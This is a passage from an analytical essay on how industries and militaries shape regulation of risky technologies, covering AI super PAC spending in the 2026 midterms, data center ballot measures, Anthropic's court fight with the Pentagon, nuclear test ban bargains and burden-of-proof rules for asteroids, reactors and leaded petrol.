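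The cryptocurrency industry had tried the same approach two years earlier. Its super PAC, Fairshake, put $200 million into the 2024 elections, and a major bill on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, then became law, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Few voters probably had strong feelings about stablecoins, so legislators could please the industry without annoying many people.

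A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit in the network, on condition that the money be spent on educating the public and not on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself. Anthropic's condition may matter less than it seems to, because a group whose educational work is already funded can spend more of its other donations on elections.

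In the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House of Representatives, Leading the Future campaigned against Bores and Public First campaigned for him. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Published totals for spending on the race differ.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
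|---|---|---|---|
| Rogelberg, June | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |
| Stan, November | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | About $23 million |
| Sledge, October | No separate figure | No separate figure | $21.3 million |

Rogelberg's total is the highest partly because it includes other groups that supported Bores. Bores's supporters spent about twice as much as his opponents, according to both sources that separate the two sides.

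Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future gained little from Bores's defeat, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause in building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On election night, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you".

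The money may not have decided the race. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. But Leading the Future, which had meant to make an example of Bores, gave him a national profile instead. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin supports AI regulation, so he has a reason to describe the attacks as a mistake, and Public First's millions must also have helped Bores.

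In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, a writer who tracks the industry's spending, said she thought the networks mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates, rather than to win one seat. She pointed out that a junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, similarly told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted politicians to know it would attack them if they pushed for regulation without consulting the industry. After the Manhattan race, politicians also knew that another part of the industry might spend twice as much to defend them.

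### Safe seats and lost races

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported in the primaries had won and one had lost, according to CNBC. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and its only loss was Bores. These records are weak evidence of influence, because the networks usually supported incumbents, who nearly always win.

The November results looked much worse. In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

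But Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), so many of these Republicans would probably have lost anyway. AI groups also spent only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That is about half a percent of all fundraising, which The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) puts at more than $16 billion. The results suggest that AI money could not save candidates in a bad year for their party, but they don't show what it might do in a close race that gets little attention.

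By autumn the two networks were mostly avoiding such races. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to Sledge. Leading the Future put most of its remaining effort into safe seats. Rick Claypool of the campaign-finance watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI.

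Spending on candidates who are sure to win makes sense if the aim is to have allies in Congress. Sledge said on an Intercept podcast that having a few members who will stop a bill can be as useful as having members who can pass one. This kind of influence doesn't show up in election results, and it may take years to appear in votes on legislation. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.

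### Data centers on the ballot

Voters were much clearer about data centers. On election day they went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, 21 of them in Ohio, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

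*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that several of the Ohio measures won with more than 70 percent of the vote, although a group linked to Leading the Future had spent heavily in the state. Campaigners usually hold such votes where they expect to win, so the results overstate national opposition a little. But in an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their own community.

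*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that the voters' main concerns were energy bills, land use and local control. These are the complaints of people who live near a large industrial site and get few of its benefits. Such neighbours organise more easily than the scattered potential victims of a catastrophe, so we can't conclude from these votes that the public would also defeat the industry over catastrophic risk.

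Local opposition could still slow frontier AI, because companies need data centers to train and run their models. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centers account for about 45 percent of the capacity planned in the United States. One of them is Texas, where governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants to halt new projects until the state passes laws on their water and electricity use. Neighbours worried about their bills may restrain AI more than people who fear it could escape human control, though companies can move some projects to other states or countries.

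It is harder to tell how much AI affected the rest of the election. In June, Rogelberg reported a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues. In the November exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Concern had probably grown, but the exit poll also made it easier for AI to appear important, because voters could call many issues a major factor without ranking them and the question combined AI with data centers. Ruddock, who sympathizes with opponents of data centers, acknowledges that a single issue rarely decides a state or national race.

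### Why would an AI company ask for rules?

By late June, groups that favour stronger AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections and their opponents $22 million, according to Rogelberg. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that was not true of election spending. Under Olson's theory, one would expect very little money on the public's side, and there might have been very little without Anthropic and people who work in the industry. Brad Carson, who heads Public First's nonprofit, told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google had also donated.

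The two networks agree on more than their attacks on each other suggest. Both support some rules for AI, including protections for children. Leading the Future wants a single national framework. Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, but Carson told CNBC that he would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. They disagree mainly about how strong federal rules must be to justify overriding state laws.

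Anthropic's support for regulation may come from conviction. Its founders left OpenAI in early 2021 over disagreements about safety, years before any state proposed rules for advanced AI. Its later dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models also put government business at risk, which a company interested only in profit would probably have avoided.

But regulation could also help Anthropic commercially, as a ban on Sunday alcohol sales helped Yandle's bootleggers. A law that requires safety plans costs little to a company that already writes them, and Anthropic's reputation for caution may attract customers. The usual worry about such regulation, that large firms use it to keep out small competitors, applies less to the RAISE Act because the act covers only the largest developers, including Anthropic.

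Anthropic's record on legislation fits both explanations. In 2024 it gave tentative support to an amended version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed. A company might ask for amendments because it sincerely wanted a workable law or because it wanted the law to match what it was already doing. A better test would be whether Anthropic supported a rule that hurt it more than its competitors, such as a limit on the most capable model at a time when Anthropic had built it. Until then, it is safest to assume that both motives are at work.

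Likewise, an investor on the other side who believes that AI will cure diseases can sincerely think that state AI laws will cause deaths, and also make a fortune if Congress overrides those laws.

A divided industry has less power than a united one, whatever the companies' motives. If one company tells a legislator that a rule is impossible to follow, the legislator can ask another company that says it would be easy. But supporters of regulation then depend on allies that are competing to build the technology, and whose interests could change if a proposed rule became expensive for them.

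### Weaker state laws, no national one

The industry has had more success in state capitals. Before the RAISE Act became law, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Her changes brought the law closer to California's. She may have wanted that for its own sake, but the industry had also been asking for greater consistency between states. According to CNBC, Leading the Future supported the final law but spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had wanted a stronger one. The final law is the kind of compromise that Peltzman's model predicts.

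Colorado gave up more, though its 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not with catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the act in court, and legislators rewrote it before any judge had ruled. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

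The industry has had less success with federal preemption of state AI laws. Republicans in Congress tried several times to pass it and failed, once because the Senate removed the provision from a bill. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told CNBC that state laws are "hurting innovation" and that overriding them would be the foundation of any Republican bill. Meanwhile, the White House has tried to act against state laws without Congress.

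| Date | Attempt | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | President Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | Colorado has weakened its law, without a court ruling |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress has not passed one |
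| June 2026 | A draft House bill from both parties would override state laws for three years | One of its two sponsors now wants to protect stronger state laws |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's | Still a proposal |

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored a draft AI bill that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In November, after the election, Trahan proposed turning the bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, into a minimum standard, so that states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does (Broadband Breakfast). Companies in states with weak laws or none would benefit from knowing what to expect, but the strict state laws that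 the industry most wants to remove would stay in place.

Preemption of state AI laws is hard for the industry to win because it requires Congress to act. The difficulty of passing a bill, which usually protects a legal business from new limits, here protects the state laws. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead his party's work on AI, told CNBC that members of both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing".

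The same obstacles help the industry when somebody proposes strict federal rules. In September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) found that the only AI measure Congress might pass before the election was a fairly weak one about electricity costs. Democrats will have more power from January, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any bill must survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. Londono works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that shares this preference, but the obstacle exists whatever one's view of regulation, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

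If neither side can pass its bill, states will remain free to enact AI laws. The companies would then have to keep bargaining with governors and legislatures state by state, which they have been trying to escape.

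## What happens when the military wants the technology?

The armed forces are part of the government, while AI companies have to lobby it from outside. When the military wants a technology, the government that would have to limit it is also one of its main beneficiaries.

### A beneficiary inside the state

A security agency largely escapes the free-riding that Olson described, because taxes pay its staff and it doesn't have to persuade anyone to contribute. Its leaders advise the president in private, and legislators consult them before voting on a treaty.

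The agency also controls much of the evidence. According to Time, during Senate hearings on a nuclear test ban in 1963, Senator Thomas Kuchel asked the chemist and former AEC commissioner Willard Libby how he would decide when some scientists supported the ban and others opposed it. Outsiders could do little to settle such a dispute because the details of the weapons were secret.

An agency can also argue that a rival will go ahead anyway. This is harder to answer than an industry's complaint about lost profits, because the rival may really do so. Suppose two countries consider giving up a weapon. For either of them, the limit is worth accepting on military grounds if

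*q* × *w* > *v*

where *v* is the military value of what the country gives up, *w* is the harm it avoids if its rival gives up the same thing, and *q* is the probability that the rival keeps its word. If *v* is 6 and *w* is 10, the country should accept only if it thinks the rival is more than 60 percent likely to comply. A general who puts the chance at 50 percent will oppose the limit, even if both countries would be safer with it.

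### What the Joint Chiefs got in 1963

In 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to nuclear tests. Years of talks failed, but the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and public fear of radioactive fallout led President Kennedy to push harder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, negotiators in Moscow in July 1963 first discussed a complete ban but could not agree on how to monitor underground tests. They instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were much easier to detect.

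The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed services, worried that the treaty would make the country less vigilant. They supported it only on condition of four "safeguards": an aggressive programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories that could keep good scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better ways to detect foreign tests. Kennedy promised all this in a letter to the Senate's leaders. The letter helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19.

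The safeguards did not satisfy Edward Teller, who had helped found the Livermore weapons laboratory and testified against the treaty. One of the treaty's supporters told the Senate that every other witness thought its benefits outweighed its risks, according to the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. That was an overstatement, because Lewis Strauss, a former AEC chairman, agreed with Teller and called the treaty "a clay pigeon". The treaty still passed with 14 votes more than the 66 it needed, but open opposition from the Joint Chiefs might have turned more than 14 supporters against it.

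The bargain ended atmospheric tests by the United States and the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, calls this a major success for public health, although France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The tradeoff was that underground tests became routine. *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* (MacDonald, 2013) recounts that the signatories conducted hundreds of them over the following decades. In 1971 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, credited these tests with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles far more effective. He had reason to praise his department's programme, but if he was right, the treaty reduced fallout without doing much to slow the arms race.

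The same calculation shows why. Suppose underground testing cut what the United States gave up from 6 to 2. If the harm avoided stayed at 10, the Joint Chiefs would need only a 20 percent chance of Soviet compliance. But the Soviet Union kept its underground tests too, so the treaty also prevented less harm. If the harm avoided fell from 10 to 4, the Chiefs would need a 50 percent chance. The safeguards made the treaty easier to accept partly by making it do less. This military calculation leaves out the benefit to people who no longer breathed fallout.

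One of the four promises was to keep the country ready for atmospheric tests. This was expensive, and underground tests had made atmospheric ones less useful, so President Ford reduced the commitment in 1976. Congress banned all spending on it in 1993.

### A halt that lasted and a treaty that failed

In 1992, with the Cold War over, Congress attached a nine-month halt in nuclear testing to a spending bill, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. The law also required all testing to end by September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019). In spring 1993 a British warhead was ready for a test in Nevada called Icecap, but the test never took place.

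The laboratories got their side payment after the halt had begun. In 1993 Congress created the Stockpile Stewardship programme, which pays them to look after warheads without exploding them and to preserve weapon-design skills. Two years later President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. In the White House's *Statement by the President on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, he promised to work for sustained funding for stewardship. Under new safeguards, he would be prepared to leave the treaty if the government could no longer vouch for an essential type of warhead, and the laboratories' directors would advise on whether that point had come.

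This won over the people who would receive the money, at least officially. As the treaty awaited a Senate vote, the directors of Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore said they were confident that stewardship would maintain the deterrent without tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Lab Directors affirm*. But in testimony the federation also published, Sandia's director, Paul Robinson, questioned three of the main benefits claimed for the treaty. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported ratification with the safeguards.

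Many retired officials opposed the treaty. Six former defense secretaries warned that confidence in the warheads would inevitably decline, according to the Congressional Record. One of them, James Schlesinger, who had also chaired the AEC, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine that stewardship would not mature until about 2010, by which time confidence might have fallen far. Former laboratory directors opposed the treaty too. They no longer depended on the programme's budget, so they may have been freer to speak, but they had spent their careers in laboratories that relied on testing.

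Opponents at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also pointed out in its *Executive Summary* on the treaty that a later Congress might stop the promised funding for stewardship. Clinton's supporters tried to meet such doubts by writing the safeguards into the Senate's resolution, which would have bound future presidents. The Senate still rejected the treaty in October 1999. Only 48 senators, nearly all of them Democrats, voted for it, 19 fewer than it needed.

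| | 1963 treaty | Complete ban of the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Side payment | Underground tests, funded laboratories, readiness and monitoring | Stockpile Stewardship and a way out if warheads became unreliable |
| What it bought | Support from the Joint Chiefs and 80 senators | Support from the Joint Chiefs and serving laboratory directors |
| What it cost | Decades of weapons development underground | Continuing expense, and laboratories still able to design weapons |

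These cases suggest that military interest does not always defeat restraint. Congress stopped the tests in 1992 before it had set up a replacement. The treaty failed in 1999 even though the country's military leaders supported it, so senators and retired officials had more to do with its defeat than the armed forces of the time.

The United States also kept its halt on nuclear testing after refusing the treaty. The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2009 that the country had not tested since September 1992. A voluntary halt is easier for the military to accept than a treaty, because a president can end it if a rival resumes testing. But it also gives the country less in return, because its rivals are just as free to resume.

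The United States gave up relatively little by showing restraint in 1963 and 1992. In 1963 it could detect whether the Soviet Union exploded a bomb in the atmosphere, and it had another way to test its own. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed. Such favourable conditions are much harder to find for military AI.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The armed forces depend on private companies for the most capable AI models. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,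 in which AI could kill without a human decision.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk.

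The government argued that commanders and elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also feared that Anthropic could change or disable Claude during a war. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which news reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that armed forces can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

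Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that surveillance laws had not anticipated what AI can do, so requiring surveillance to be "lawful" gave too little protection. He said the company did not object to the operation that one of its executives had asked about, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

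The Pentagon and Anthropic may have disagreed less than their statements suggested. The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that remained its policy, Anthropic's limits would have blocked little that the Pentagon wanted to do. But policies change, and a commander may not want to find out during a battle how a supplier interprets its limits.

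Secrecy weakened Anthropic's position as well. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the two bans. Even if the Pentagon had signed them, Anthropic would mostly have had to trust it to comply.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled first, on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the appeals court's reasoning.

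| | August ruling | September ruling |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", even with good motives, on the majority's reading |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It cannot alter or shut down a model already in use | It shapes how each new version behaves |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
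| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked, but she objected to the much broader penalties and doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

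The appeals court's majority took the military danger more seriously. It worried that an "overly constrained" model could shut down and make an operation fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

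Courts defer to security agencies more than to most industries. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

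So far neither side has got what it wanted. Anthropic kept its limits but says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon did not get Anthropic's model on its own terms, and it pushed out a supplier whose model Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities".

But Anthropic's refusal did little to stop the military from using AI in the ways it objected to. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns. One company's refusal limits the military only if its competitors also refuse or its model is much better than theirs. Still, employees of OpenAI and Google, technology trade associations and retired senior officers all filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The trade associations had good reason to, since the Pentagon could give one of their members the same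 label.

### A command built around autonomy

Five days after the September ruling, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. He said the war in Ukraine had shown the need for a system that could adapt quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Cheap drones have destroyed far more expensive equipment there, so the Pentagon has a strong reason to reorganise whether or not it wants weapons that choose their own targets. Many of the command's drones will have human pilots.

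The command would also create a new group of beneficiaries. A memo of 30 November gives officials until 4 December to direct the services on career fields in robotics and until 7 January to propose a commander, and it requires the command to start work by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will also set up its own part of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Within a few years, many officers could owe their promotions to autonomous weapons, much as researchers come to depend on the experiments they were trained to do. These officers would have personal as well as military reasons to oppose limits on the weapons.

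The companies that make the weapons have ties to these plans. Hegseth named Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and Elon Musk as co-directors of a related project on the future of warfare. Congress still has a say, because a new command of this kind needs a law. But according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act, so refusing to pass a law might only slow the plan down.

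### Writing rules with the countries that have the weapons

In November 2026, governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). On 21 November the conference agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether they would be binding.

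The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that the opponents included countries that already have the technology, as one would expect if beneficiaries resist limits. The support of 100 countries is also less impressive than it sounds, because a country without advanced autonomous weapons gives up little by promising not to use them. Some of those countries may still be giving something up, since cheap drones could one day help a small army against a large one.

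The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Russia's objections prevented a stronger mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without Russia or the United States, but a treaty without the main military powers would leave out the countries whose restraint matters most. The 1963 test ban also began with only a few countries, but they included the two that had tested the most nuclear weapons.

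Compliance would also be harder to check. An atmospheric nuclear test spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect, but a drone that asks a person for permission to fire may look just like one that doesn't. A software update could turn one into the other. In the earlier sum, *q* is therefore low. Negotiators might do better to limit things inspectors can see, or to require records of who approved an attack, though a government may be unwilling to show those records to an enemy.

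### Asteroids and the missing rival

Governments have little reason to fear another country's asteroid search. If China discovers a dangerous asteroid before the United States does, Americans are safer, and sharing the asteroid's orbit reveals little about either country's weapons. The usual problem is free-riding, though a wish for prestige can reduce it.

Two countries can share observations without first giving up a weapon, and they don't need to trust each other much because another team can check an orbit by looking at the same object.

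Security interests return when countries move from finding asteroids to deflecting them. A large nuclear explosive kept ready for an asteroid could worry a rival even if its owner sincerely intended it only for that purpose, and using it in space would conflict with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Weapons laboratories already have a small stake in deflection work. If a government asked to change the treaty for planetary defense, its rivals would have to decide whether agreeing would help stop an asteroid or weaken a limit on nuclear weapons.

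## Who has to prove danger, and who has to prove safety?

Rival countries would want proof that an asteroid was on its way before they allowed a nuclear explosive in space. How much proof they should want depends on whether it would be worse to allow the explosive needlessly or to block it when it was needed. The proof required for a reactor, a fuel additive or an AI model should also depend on which mistake would be worse.

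### Two kinds of mistake

A government that is unsure about a hazard can err by stopping something safe or by allowing something dangerous. The burden of proof determines which mistake is more common, because whoever has the burden loses when the evidence falls short.

Suppose experts put the chance that a new product is dangerous at 20 percent, and nobody can refine that estimate. If critics must show that the product is more likely than not to be dangerous, they fail and it goes on sale. If the maker must show that it is at least 95 percent likely to be safe, the maker fails and it stays off the market. Across 100 such products, the first rule allows all of them to be sold, including 20 dangerous ones, while the second blocks them all, including 80 safe ones.

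Which rule is better depends on the stakes. Say each safe product is worth $1 billion to society. If each dangerous one does $2 billion of damage, allowing all 100 brings $80 billion of benefits and $40 billion of damage. If each does $10 billion of damage, the total damage is $200 billion, and it would be better to stop them all. In general, a product is worth allowing if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*

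where *p* is the probability that it is dangerous, *B* is the benefit if it is safe and *H* is the harm if it is not. A company that keeps much of *B* and would pay little of *H* will want to go ahead at a much higher *p* than society should accept.

For a catastrophe, the acceptable risk is very small. If *H* is $10 trillion and *B* is $1 billion, *p* has to be below about 1 in 10,000. Nobody can establish that by trial and error, because it would take about 30,000 trials without a disaster, by the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections. Critics can't easily show that the risk is higher either, unless the disaster happens. So with the largest dangers, the side that has the burden of proof will usually lose. A developer can also raise the acceptable risk by claiming a larger benefit. If *B* is $1 trillion, it rises to about 9 percent.

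The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. Makers have little reason to pay for a study that might find harm if they can keep selling until somebody proves it. They will pay for studies when they have to prove safety, but they will probably want to choose the studies too.

### An asteroid at 3 percent

About a month after astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 passed 1 percent, and the International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies, issued a warning. Its members had agreed long before to warn governments about any object wider than about 10 metres with at least a 1 percent chance of impact. Under the same criteria, space agencies start to plan possible missions at 1 percent if the object is wider than about 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. Planning for measures on the ground, such as evacuations,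 starts at 10 percent for objects wider than about 20 metres that could hit within 20 years.

Astronomers also rate such threats on a public scale, the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10. According to Johnson (2025), in *Security, Policy and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense*, an object capable of local destruction reaches level 3 when its chance of hitting Earth is 1 percent or more. Officials should then pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away, although new observations will most likely return the object to level 0.

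NASA's estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose from 1.3 percent in late January 2025 to 3.1 percent on 18 February, then fell to 0.004 percent by 24 February. The rise looked alarming but was a normal effect of better measurement. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions in 2032 form a line 980,000 kilometres long, and Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies on that line. Earth then covers 1.3 percent of it. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, Earth covers 3.1 percent. When a few more observations shorten the line so that Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops almost to zero.

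Of 100 asteroids with a 1 percent chance of hitting, about 99 will miss. Astronomers accept these false alarms because each takes up little more than telescope time. No company would accept a rule that halted its product at a 1 percent chance of danger, since about 99 of every 100 halts would be mistakes. Asteroid estimates are also easy to check, because observatories send their measurements to a public clearing house and several teams calculate the orbit separately. For one asteroid, the European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8 percent, close to NASA's. By contrast, the risk estimates in the dispute over bird flu experiments differed by a factor of millions.

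This agreement might not have survived a harder decision. The asteroid was due to fade from view in spring 2025 and not return until 2028. If the chance of impact had still been 3 percent when it faded, governments would have had to consider paying hundreds of millions of dollars for a spacecraft they would probably not need. Kendal and colleagues quote an earlier article which judged that gathering information was unlikely to meet opposition, but that planning a defense might have met some. India was one possible impact site, and the space agencies' own planning group has noted that no nation seems willing to take responsibility for planetary defense.

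Johnson expects leaders in that position to feel pressure both to wait for better data and to do something bold that satisfies their voters. Governments have agreed on when to begin planning but not on the probability at which somebody must launch.

### What a reactor's owner must show

American law puts the burden of proving safety on the company that wants to run a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger the public, and the company has to supply the analysis. At a hearing, opponents must first raise a specific objection with some support for it, and the company then has to prove its case on that point.

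The standard is adequate protection, which is less than perfect safety. Congress never defined "adequate", so the NRC has had to decide what it means. In 1986 the commission set a goal that a plant should add no more than a tenth of 1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Engineers can't observe a risk so small, so they have to calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Proving that a plant is safe therefore requires, in part, a convincing calculation.

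When safety has to be proved also matters. Labour unions went to court over the reactor near Detroit that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had approved in 1956 against its experts' advice. They argued that the AEC should have settled the safety questions before construction. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that the AEC could wait until the owners applied to operate the plant. Justice William Douglas objected that by then the owners would have spent millions, and the momentum would be on their side. The legal burden of proof was the same at either stage, but after construction an official who ruled against the company would be writing off a finished reactor.

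Part of the burden of proof shifts to the NRC once a plant has its licence. If the NRC then wants an extra safety feature, it must generally show that the feature would add substantial protection and justify its cost. This test doesn't apply if the plant needs the feature for adequate protection. Owners who have invested billions of dollars have a fair claim to stable rules, but the test sets a higher standard for acting on a danger discovered after licensing than on one discovered before.

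### Leaded petrol and the demand for data

In 1923 American filling stations began selling petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which stops engines from knocking. The next year five workers who handled the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died. Sales stopped, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference to decide whether to resume them.

The Ethyl company, owned by General Motors and Standard Oil, made the additive. Its medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, told the conference that the company would give up the additive if somebody showed it to be an actual danger to the public. But he argued that opinions were not enough reason to throw away a product that saved so much fuel. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in use nearly everywhere before the public noticed.

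Kehoe's position sounds reasonable, because the additive did save fuel and the workers had died from doses far above anything a driver would encounter. A government committee then examined 252 men, some of whom worked around leaded petrol, and in 1926 found no good grounds for a ban. It also wanted the government to keep studying the question, but the government largely left that work to Kehoe, whose laboratory in Cincinnati depended on money from Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont. Jerome Nriagu, an environmental scientist, wrote in 1998 that Kehoe's "show me the data" approach dominated American thinking about lead for decades.

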